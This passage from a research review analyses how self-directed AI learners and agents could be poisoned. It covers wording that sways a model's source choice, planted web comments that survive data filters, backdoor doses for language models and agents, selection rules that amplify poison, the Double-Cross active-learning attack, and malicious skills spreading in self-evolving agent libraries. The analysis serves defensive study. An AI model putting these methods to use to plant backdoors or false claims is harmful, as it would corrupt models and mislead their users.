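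CORE, a method that revises text according to how models rank it, produced the version ranked first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, where chance would give about 17%. The ChatGPT result is less surprising than the others because the team used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve the text in the last stage of preparation.

The advantage depended heavily on the details of the test. Any two of the three products agreed on the best version for only 49% to 66% of brands. CORE's rate on ChatGPT was 93.8% when the pages were listed in one fixed order and 73.8% when that order was reversed. On Gemini, CORE came first for under 30% of brands in both orders. When ChatGPT had to find the six pages from a brand's main page, CORE's rate was 46.3%, which suggests that even a small search step can reduce the effect.

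Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, preferred the original version most often and ranked CORE's version last on average. An attacker who prepares a page using one model could therefore make it less attractive to another. Knowing which model a learner uses to judge its sources would help the attacker.

None of the versions was tested against a better-known competitor or contradicted an established fact. The results show that wording can determine which source a model chooses when the sources are otherwise equal, but not that it could make a current model prefer an unknown website to a respected one on a question of fact.

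### When the choice feeds training

A false answer from a search agent can disappear once someone corrects the source. DuckDuckGo, for example, appears to have stopped repeating the rabies claim. But if a learner trains on a false claim, the claim can remain after the page is gone and appear in answers that cite no source.

The learner's design determines which search-agent results are relevant. In ALAS, a false claim that the research agent accepts can become a training example, so the success rates above are a reasonable guide to this step. Internet Explorer trains on every image it downloads before discarding any, so an attacker only has to influence the query and the search results.

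A learner that trains directly on the text of web pages may select them without ever checking whether their claims are true. It might recognise a page as doubtful when answering a question, yet still train on it. A learner that scores well on tests like *SafeSearch* would therefore be protected only if it used the same judgement when selecting its training data.

Even for a system like ALAS, the share of poisoned training examples depends on both the attack's success rate and how often the attacker's page appears in searches. Suppose a learner writes 1,000 training examples about household water filters, each from a separate search. If the attacker's page appears in 5% of the searches, and the agent accepts its claim in 30% of those cases, 15 examples, or 1.5%, will contain the claim. *SafeSearch* and *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* estimate the success rate under artificial conditions, but they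 can't estimate how often an attacker's page would appear, because the researchers inserted the pages themselves.

Some of this material will reach learners without any intention to poison them. Companies already rewrite their pages to appeal to AI search engines. Nestaas and colleagues found that each seller gains by manipulating the model, whatever the others do, but that all sellers get fewer recommendations when everyone does it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity could be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective. A self-directed learner that researches consumer products would collect these pages whatever their purpose.

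### Agents that choose whole datasets

The agents in PostTrainBench mostly choose ready-made datasets instead of individual web pages. The closest experiment is again by Nestaas and colleagues, who tested how models choose among plugins (external tools) by reading their descriptions.

Changing only a plugin's description made a model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose that plugin over a comparable one. Some plugins went from never being chosen to being chosen more than 90% of the time. Ordinary praise wasn't enough, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors worked, even without an explicit instruction to choose the plugin.

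The mislabelled datasets in PostTrainBench suggest that a dataset's description could influence an agent in much the same way. An agent that chose an attacker's dataset could also take in far more data than it would from a web page.

The attack may be harder than with plugins, because an agent can read some of a dataset's examples, train on a sample and measure the result. Agents also often search for well-known datasets by name, and those searches may never return an unfamiliar one. An attacker would probably need a dataset that is mostly genuine and useful, with a small amount of planted material, and a way to publicize the dataset.

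None of the experiments in this section attacked an agent while it was choosing training data, so the comparison with plugins is untested. Existing defences may not transfer well to this setting, since most of the defensive work in the papers that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed addresses injected instructions and less of it addresses poisoning.

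## How much planted content survives filtering, and how much changes a model

After a learner or crawler picks up the attacker's page, the planted text can change the model only if enough of it gets through the software that extracts and filters web pages. Researchers have measured how much gets through and how much is needed to change a model, but almost entirely on large fixed datasets for language models.

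### From a web page to a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues introduce HalfLife, a method for estimating the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first term is the chance that an outsider can put text on the page. The second is the chance that the text remains after a crawler copies the page and software extracts its main text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

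The team applied this to public comments without posting any. In stored Common Crawl pages, they replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction and filtering software behind Dolma 3. The last column of the table applies their results to a million pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
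| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages, so the chance of inclusion is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference.) An attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages to get 250 planted comments into the training set, but would post only about 6,300 comments because most of those pages have no comments.

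The real number could be lower or higher than this estimate. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. The team also replaced comments that had already got past spam filters and moderators, so the estimate assumes that a planted comment would too. But much of the loss depends on the page rather than the comment, and an attacker can choose pages more likely to survive, for example by avoiding those in other languages. Improving the comment itself seems to help little. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly, probably because the filters assess the whole page.

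The team points out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach that share, and each affected document would contain only a few dozen planted words.

These figures apply to a developer who trains on much of the web. If an attacker scattered 6,300 comments over two billion pages, a self-directed learner that read 10,000 of those pages would probably miss them all. For such a learner, the first term depends on whether the pages it chooses accept comments.

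### Why advertisements don't work

Ads that an automated auction selects when someone opens a page are unlikely to carry planted text into Common Crawl, although they look like another cheap way to put text on other people's websites. Common Crawl stores each page as the server sends it, before a browser has run the scripts that fetch the ad. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million slots for such ads on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty containers, and none held a text ad.

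The team then loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser that runs scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the contents of such frames out of the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. The text was stray code and links that Google suggests when no ad is available.

Advertising might still reach a learner that works from screenshots, which show the page as a person would see it. The study also left out sponsored articles, which are part of the page's own text.

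### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues put four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph.

Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger meant to unlock them survived in only 6.7%. Random characters survived in 1.2%, and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%.

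These results support the earlier guess that ALAS, which trains only on a model's paraphrases, is more exposed to false claims than to backdoors with odd triggers. Planted content would survive at different rates in ALAS, because ALAS combines several sources and keeps only what answers its questions.

### Deliberately bad pages in real datasets

HalfLife is a simulation, but some of the deliberately bad text that website owners use against AI crawlers has already reached real collections. The 564 distinct documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl date from January to June 2026. Of these, 495 came from the crawler trap Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made trap and 14 from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies deliberate errors.

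The tools' developers ran all three addresses. The team also checked five other addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, including one where someone else was running Poison Fountain, and found none of the tools' output from those addresses in Common Crawl. The results show that an ordinary crawler will store such material, but not that other website owners who install these tools have affected training data.

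The search probably missed some documents. Poison Fountain writes a new text for every request, so nobody can search an archive for known copies. The team also found 4,353 documents from two websites run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap, but left them out of the count because no Reddit post had disclosed those sites.

The two 2025 crawls that the team searched had stored 36 Nepenthes pages, and FineWeb kept one of them, or about 3%. Later archived pages passed the team's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters at the same rate.

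Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material, so nobody has shown that it affects them. The Poison Fountain documents contain different errors, so together they probably don't teach a model any one false claim or behaviour.

### Filters check form, not truth

The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain to measure how well filters would remove its output. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found that 68% had at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic. The team then tested the text with copies of the filters for FineWeb and two other public training sets, C4 and DCLM-baseline. The table shows how much of each kind of text survived.

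| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the Poison Fountain text that the filters rejected broke the same rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation broke this rule even more often, so the low figures for Poison Fountain don't mean that the filters detected its errors. Unfiltered Common Crawl has even lower figures under two of the filters, partly because only 28% of it is in English.

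Code passed much more easily. The filters behind StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered GitHub code. Of the code samples that people checked, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. However, StarCoder2's developers took code from public repositories, so someone would have to upload Poison Fountain's output to one before it could enter such a dataset.

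Formatting can strongly affect whether a page survives filtering. In another test, Zhang and colleagues recreated the page format of the blogger's trap and filled it with meaningless generated text. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% after the team removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

Quality classifiers did no better. The classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly higher than the 1.14 it gave ordinary FineWeb text. A learner that selects its training data by a similar score could also fail to filter out such text.

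Poisoned examples from three published attacks known to change models passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. Developers designed these filters to remove junk, so they can miss false statements that are well written.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure the amount of planted content as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the data for models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. If an attack always needs a fixed share, it gets harder as datasets grow, because 0.1% of a trillion words is a billion words.

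In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, half of them on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter and the others on half or twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

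The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The experiment included three training runs of each combination, for a total of 72 models.

The clean text presumably never contains the trigger, so adding more of it may do little to weaken the association between the trigger and the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. They found the same pattern for a second backdoor, which made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German.

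Both behaviours are simple, and a more complicated one may need a much larger dose. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that types commands into a computer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They wanted the agent to respond to a trigger by producing a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then gave each the same three stages of clean post-training.

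At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents, the result depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a type of file path that can occur in ordinary requests, the largest model produced the command in 50.9% of attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of the requests. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than mock conversations that demonstrated it, which reached only 3.2% even with the file path.

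Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses for the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the finished agent produced the command for 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. With about 50,000 documents, it did so for 0.8%. The difference is probably noise, because each dose had only one training run. The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used in the gibberish experiment, but their total length was similar, at about 500,000 tokens.

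A developer would have trouble noticing either backdoor. The poisoned agents almost never produced the command on clean requests. On general tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, versus 58.3% for the clean one.

### Whether 250 comments are as good as 250 documents

Graf and colleagues use the 250-document result to illustrate what a comment campaign would require, and this is the basis of the 190,000 pages calculated above. But a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

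If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training data to match 250 poisoned documents, and would have to try about six million pages to get them there. If the number of times the trigger appears in training matters instead, 250 comments might be enough. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their typical length, so their results don't show which matters. The surrounding page text may not weaken the attack much, because their documents also put the trigger after unrelated text.

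The two studies also used different poison. HalfLife measured the survival of fluent questions and answers, whereas the 250 documents contained long stretches of random tokens, which rewriting almost always removes. The figure of 190,000 pages therefore combines the survival rate of fluent text with the dose of random-token documents, and is best treated as a rough minimum.

The training runs by Graf and colleagues are a closer match for comments. They wrote short questions and answers favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and poisoned each training set with 40 of them, repeated as often as needed to reach the intended poison rate. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the company names swapped. The model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the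 time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

These results are reported by poison rate, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the rates can be converted into amounts of poison. The table pairs models that received similar amounts. The larger model in each pair trained on roughly nine to eleven times as much text as the smaller one.

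| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | +9.5 points (65 million parameters) | +11.1 points (709 million) |
| About 560,000 | +16.0 points (150 million) | +11.2 points (1.3 billion) |
| About 2.7 million | +18.6 points (65 million) | +17.6 points (709 million) |
| About 5.6 million | +20.1 points (150 million) | +18.7 points (1.3 billion) |

In three of the four pairs, the two figures differ by no more than about two points. So the amount of poison seems to predict the shift better than its share of the data does, as in the backdoor experiments. This may hold only where the clean text is fairly neutral. A false claim that thousands of genuine pages contradict could well need more poison.

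The amounts are also large for a comment campaign. At 50 tokens per comment, 270,000 tokens is about 5,400 comments. The smallest dose in the study, about 500 comments for the smallest model, produced a shift of 3 points, so 250 comments would probably do very little to shift a preference.

### What is left after post-training

These shifts shrank when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, and in the largest models they almost disappeared. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the 19.0-point shift at the highest dose fell to 2.6 points. A dose ten times smaller left 3.3 points, which suggests that the remainder in this model was mostly noise. The scores come from only 20 test statements for each of three pairs of companies. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and answer, the final shift was −0.3 points.

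Zhang, Rando and colleagues report more lasting effects. Three of their four attacks measurably persisted through post-training at a poison rate of 0.1%, and making the model write gibberish worked at a rate of only 0.001%. But Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training. Their 250-document result therefore shows what can happen to a model in pretraining, but it doesn't show what users of the finished product would experience.

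The studies also found different effects of model size. In the company experiment, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the command experiment, larger models were more vulnerable after post-training. With the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Chance also affects the results, since the middle model's figure is an average of three training runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

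The type of behaviour may explain part of the disagreement. Post-training teaches a model how to answer ordinary questions, and a preference between two companies shows up in those answers. The post-training data may never include a backdoor's trigger, in which case training is less likely to remove the response. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues' backdoors also had triggers. The number of planted documents probably matters too, since the command experiment used about 2,000 times as many.

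Nobody has tested any of this on models as large as those leading companies now train. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters.

### A learner that fine-tunes on what it has just collected

ALAS and the agents in PostTrainBench fine-tune models that someone else has already trained. In the pretraining studies, clean post-training comes after the poison and can weaken its effect. A learner like ALAS takes in the poison after that stage and may get no clean training until the next round.

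Earlier training on a lot of clean text doesn't seem to protect a model. Souly and colleagues trained a model on poisoned batches at three points in its pretraining, roughly a quarter of the way through, halfway through and almost at the end. Each time, the model learned the language-switching backdoor after about four batches. Those batches contained around 4,000 poisoned samples with no clean ones in between, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough.

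The same team also tested fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

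This range covers the PostTrainBench agent described earlier, which cut its 203,178 training examples to 20,000. If one of its sources had contained 250 poisoned examples and the agent had cut the data at random, about 25 would have remained. An attacker who uploads a dataset would therefore need to allow for agents that use only part of it.

Backdoor experiments may be a poor guide to how many examples it takes to teach a model a false claim. In the earlier example about water filters, 15 of a learner's 1,000 training examples contained the attacker's claim. That is far fewer than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, although the poison rate, 1.5%, is much higher. But ALAS is designed to learn new facts from small sets of examples. If 15 examples are enough to teach it a true fact, they are probably enough to teach it a false one, as long as the other 985 don't contradict it. Atreja's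 published results don't show how many examples ALAS needs per fact.

Internet Explorer learns from images without text. Carlini and colleagues' attack, which replaced 1,000 images per target, depended on captions, so it provides little guidance on how many poisoned images would be needed to affect such a system.

Later rounds of clean data would probably weaken planted behaviour, but perhaps not quickly. After Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 training steps on clean text, at a pace that depended on how the poisoned samples had been distributed. A model that gathers its own data may train for far fewer steps per round, and a poisoned source that stays in its collection could supply the same claim again in every round.

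## How the learner's selection rule and repeated training can amplify planted content

Most of the filters measured so far separate usable text from junk. A self-directed learner usually also selects for items that are relevant to its goal, new to it, or about something its predictions are uncertain on. An attacker can write a page that meets these criteria better than most honest pages do. Poison may then make up a larger share of the training data than of the pages the learner found, and training on it can affect what the learner collects next.

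### How selection changes the poisoned share

Let p be the attacker's share of the candidates, meaning all the items the learner fetches and considers. Suppose the selection rule accepts a fraction a_p of the planted items and a fraction a_c of the clean ones, and let r = a_p / a_c. After selection, the poison rate, as a share of training items, is

q = p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

If the attacker supplied 0.1% of the candidates (p = 0.001) and the selection rule accepts them 20 times as often as clean ones (r = 20), the poisoned share of the selected data is q = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.999), or about 2%. As long as p·r is small, the rule multiplies the poison rate by about r.

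A rule can accept at most all of the planted items, so r can't exceed 1/a_c. An attacker can therefore gain more when the learner keeps fewer clean items. A rule that keeps half of them can at most double the poison rate, while one that keeps 5% can multiply it by up to 20.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often deliberately bad text passes ordinary filters, which gives some idea of r for those filters. None of the text was designed to pass a particular filter. Poison Fountain's text was about 1.5 times as likely as unfiltered Common Crawl pages to pass FineWeb's filters, 3.3 times as likely to pass C4's, and half as likely to pass DCLM-baseline's. Meaningless text in the page format of a blogger's crawler trap was almost 11 times as likely as the Common Crawl pages to pass FineWeb's filters, partly because most of those pages weren't in English.

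A selection rule can increase the share of poisoned items in the training data by rejecting clean ones. Suppose a learner considers 200,000 candidates, including 200 from the attacker, and accepts all 200 but only 5% of the rest. It then trains on 200 planted items and 9,990 clean ones. A random sample of the same size would include about 10 planted items. A learner that trained on every candidate would also take in all 200, but along with 199,800 clean items.

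How exposed a selective learner is depends on the attack. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, it may be about as exposed as a learner that trains on everything, and much more exposed than one that picks at random. If the attack plants a false claim that genuine pages contradict, a selection rule that discards those pages also removes the correction, which can leave the learner more exposed than if it had trained on everything.

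### What an attacker can do with Internet Explorer's relevance score

An attacker can tailor poison to the learner's selection rule. If the rule selects for relevance, the attacker imitates material the learner already rates highly. If it selects for novelty, a false claim has an advantage over a true one, because other pages don't repeat the false claim. If it selects items the learner's model predicts poorly, an invented fact will score well for the same reason.

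Internet Explorer scores images for relevance and keeps the better-scoring half of each batch, which can at most double the poison rate in later rounds. It also uses the scores to decide what to search for. On average, a concept that moves from the lowest-ranked group into the top 250 becomes about 4,600 times as likely to be chosen as a search.

A high score also raises the predictions for related concepts. Let k be the similarity in meaning between two concepts, which is 1 for identical concepts and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the simplest case, where the system has tried only one concept and makes no allowance for noise, raising that concept's score by Δ raises the prediction for a related concept by k·Δ. Planted images don't change the bonus for uncertain predictions, because it depends only on which concepts the system has tried.

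Suppose the system is learning about pets, and an attacker fills the results for "sundial" with altered pet photographs. The score for "sundial" rises, and so do the predicted scores for "hourglass" and "obelisk". If the attacker has planted images under those names too, the system finds them sooner. If not, it soon tries "hourglass", gets ordinary pictures of hourglasses, and replaces the prediction with a low score. The error therefore lasts only for search terms where the attacker has planted images.

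Li and colleagues scored images by their similarity to the target dataset because similar images produce larger updates to the network. An attacker who makes a planted image score well may therefore increase both its chance of selection and its influence on the model.

All of this is reasoning from the published algorithm. No published experiment seems to have attacked Internet Explorer's relevance score.

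### Double-Cross: an attack on a rule that prefers uncertain items

Researchers have tested this kind of exploitation in active learning, where a model picks the unlabelled items it expects to learn most from and people label them. Many systems pick the items the model is least certain about. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, points out that this helps an attacker who places poisoned items near the boundary between two classes, because the system will often select them.

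Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, built a complete attack on image classifiers that use such a rule. The rule subtracts the model's confidence in its second choice of label from its confidence in the first. If the difference, called the margin, is small enough, the system sends the image to human labellers. The attacker can submit images and query the model, but can't see its parameters or change any labels. The attack works as follows:

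1. The attacker trains an image generator to produce a faint noise pattern, which will serve as the backdoor's trigger. The pattern has to make the model uncertain without being bright enough for people to notice.
2. The attacker adds the pattern to genuine pictures of one class, such as Rottweilers, and submits them. The system selects them because their margins are small, and people correctly label them as Rottweilers.
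3. The model retrains on these pictures and learns to associate the pattern with the label.
4. The attacker later adds a stronger version of the pattern to some other picture, and the model classifies it as a Rottweiler.

Checking the labels wouldn't reveal this attack, because every label is correct.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report that the model gave triggered pictures the attacker's label more than 90% of the time and lost no accuracy on normal pictures. The attack was weaker on two datasets of much smaller images. When the attacker could see the model's labels but not its confidence, success averaged 68% on one and 48% on the other.

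In an ImageNet test with Rottweilers, 778 of the 1.2 million training images contained the trigger, a poison rate of about 0.065%. These images were concentrated under one label, and because ImageNet averages about 1,280 images per class, they were equivalent to 60% of a normal class.

Adding 256 triggered pictures in each of two training rounds made the attack stronger than adding all 512 in one. An attacker can therefore plant fewer pictures at a time and rely on the system to keep retraining.

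The team also tested selection and labelling on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial platform, using their own model to avoid affecting customers. All the triggered pictures met the platform's default selection rule. Human workers gave 98.1% of them the label the attacker wanted and correctly labelled 99.1% of the clean pictures.

Training the attack's generator took up to about 520,000 queries to the model, which an attacker could make only if the learner's model were open to the public while the learner was still collecting data. A self-directed learner would be easier to attack in one respect, because it has no human labellers to deceive. But with a model like Internet Explorer, which trains without labels, the attacker would have no label to attach to the trigger.

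Removing unusual images to defend against the attack would often discard the ones active learning needs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried a training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes. On one of the small-image datasets, it reduced the attack's success rate from over 60% to 15.5% in one test and 23.2% in another.

Other attacks don't need anyone to label the poison. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) manipulated such models by adding unlabelled examples equal to 0.1% of the dataset. He notes that developers review unlabelled data less than labelled data. A self-directed learner's data may get no human review.

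### When training affects the next collection

A self-directed learner searches for its own training data, whereas an active learning system receives items that the attacker submits. Training can also change where the self-directed learner searches, and a simple model shows when this matters.

Let p₀ be the attacker's share of the candidates before any planted item has influenced the learner's searches, and let s_t be the poison rate after selection in round t. Suppose the poison accepted in one round leads the learner to more of the attacker's pages and so adds g·s_t to the attacker's share of the next round's candidates. As long as these shares are small,

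s_{t+1} ≈ r · (p₀ + g·s_t)

If r·g is less than 1, the poison rate levels off at r·p₀ / (1 − r·g). With p₀ = 0.1%, r = 2 and g = 0.25, it reaches 0.4%, twice what selection alone would produce. If r·g is greater than 1, the rate keeps growing until the attacker runs out of pages or the shares become too large for the approximation to hold.

No published study seems to have measured g for a self-directed learner. It may be close to zero for agents like those in PostTrainBench, if they rarely revise their initial strategy. It could be larger for Internet Explorer, which changes its searches after every round and scores new images with the network it is training. Planted images could in principle change that network so that similar images score higher. But Internet Explorer also trains on the target dataset in every round and scores every new image against it, which should limit the drift.

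Feedback can also spread mistakes that nobody planted. NELL, a web-reading system begun in 2010, used beliefs it had already extracted to help it find new ones. Suppose such a system classifies "internet cookies" as baked goods. It may then learn from sentences about deleting cookies that people delete baked goods, and start to classify other things people delete, such as computer files, as baked goods too. Researchers call this semantic drift. NELL had periodic human curation as a check, which a learner with little human supervision would lack.

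### Moving a detector a little at a time

An attacker can also exploit repeated training without steering any searches, by making many small changes that each look normal. Researchers first studied such attacks in security software. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. These detectors need regular retraining because traffic changes. An attacker can add slightly odd traffic before each retraining and increase it over time, until the detector accepts what it would once have flagged. Security researchers compare this to boiling a frog slowly. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) later studied such attacks on neural networks that monitor industrial equipment.

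Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the limits of such an attack on a very simple detector. The detector represents each item as a point in space and computes the average of its training points, the centroid. It accepts a new point only if the point lies within a distance R of the centroid, then uses the accepted points to update the centroid.

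The attacker wants the detector to accept a point that now lies outside the boundary. The best strategy is to keep submitting points just inside the boundary, in the direction of that target. Each accepted point pulls the centroid, and the boundary with it, slightly towards the target. Let n be the number of original training points, i the number of attack points, and D the distance the centroid has moved, measured in units of R. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the result depends on what the detector remembers:

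- **It keeps all its data.** D is at most ln(1 + i/n). Each new point has less influence than the one before, so the effort grows exponentially with the distance.
- **It keeps a sliding window of n points.** D = i/n, at least when it discards an average or randomly chosen point for each new one. Discarding the oldest point gives much the same result. Every attack point has the same influence, so the effort grows only in proportion to the distance.

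The table gives the number of attack points needed with n = 1,000.

| Distance to move the centroid | Keeps all data | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 R | 197 | 180 |
| 1 R | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 R | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 R | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all data makes large shifts much harder but hardly helps against small ones. Small shifts mattered in Kloft and Laskov's tests on real web traffic because the 20 types of attack they examined lay only 0.06 to 0.18 R outside the boundary. Keeping all data also makes the detector slow to adapt to real changes.

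Limiting the attacker's share of the data gives much stronger protection. Suppose the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the new points and the rest are clean. On average, the attacker's points push the centroid outwards in proportion to ν, while the clean points pull it back in proportion to (1 − ν)·D. The two effects balance at D = ν / (1 − ν), and the attacker can't expect to move the centroid any further, however long the attack lasts. For an attacker who supplies 5% of the new points, this limit is about 0.053 R.

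For the 20 types of attack, this formula predicts that the attacker must supply at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the data. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%.

This limit assumes that the detector goes on accepting all the clean data. In practice, once the boundary has moved far enough, some clean points fall outside it. The detector then rejects them and the attacker's share of the accepted points rises, as in the selection formula when a_c falls, so the centroid can move faster. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to stop updating and restore a safe earlier version if the false-alarm rate, α, exceeds a set limit. The bound then becomes

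D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the centroid can move about 0.058 R on average, only slightly more than before.

These results apply to a self-directed learner only by analogy, because a neural network doesn't have a single centre that moves in a straight line. The closest match would be a learner that measures relevance by similarity to what it has recently collected. That measure could drift, which is less of a problem for a learner that compares everything with a fixed reference set. The bound also requires ν to stay constant. If accepted poison leads the learner to more of the attacker's pages, ν increases and so does the limit.

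### Agents that store what they learn

Some of the clearest recent evidence about feedback comes from agents that don't change their model's weights. These agents, which researchers call self-evolving, save what they learn as skills or memories and look them up later. A skill may be code or written instructions for a type of task.

Poisoning an agent's stored skills works differently from poisoning a model's weights. One bad skill can take effect the next time the agent retrieves it, without hundreds of similar examples. Clean skills compete with it for retrieval but don't dilute it as clean training text might. A person can read a bad skill and delete it, but can't do the same with a belief spread across billions of weights. These results therefore show how planted content can reproduce in a loop, but not how much of it a model would absorb through training.

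*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that write new skills by imitating existing ones. The attacker publishes a few malicious skills in a shared library and doesn't need the agent to run them. When the agent retrieves one as an example, it may copy the harmful code into a new skill, save that skill under a different name, and run it later.

Across six models and 153 programming tasks, the agents wrote and stored a new malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. Their libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted. The attacker had designed the planted skills to encourage copying. Even without this design, one model copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks.

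The agents retrieve skills by comparing their descriptions with the current task, which gives an attacker another relevance rule to exploit. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the planted descriptions to match one type of task, the infection rate rose to as much as 86.7%.

After the team withdrew the original skills, three of the six models stayed infected because the agents kept copying their own copies. With one model, the rate was still 68% in the fifth round. In the simple model above, p₀ had fallen to zero and the feedback alone sustained the infection. A warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced the rate to 6.7% or less, so preventing the copying may be easier than cleaning up after it.

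In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026), the attacker has less access and can only send the agent tasks, like any other user. The agent records how it carried out the tasks, and a second component turns these records into a skill. The attacker designs the tasks so that the records repeatedly show the agent taking a particular extra action whenever a trigger is present. The second component then keeps this pattern as a rule in the skill.

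With one model, the resulting skills carried out the attacker's action in 45.6% of triggered tasks on one skill-building system and 51.1% on another, compared with zero after normal use. Averages for other models reached 70.6%. Accuracy on clean tasks was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than after normal use, a drop an operator might not notice.

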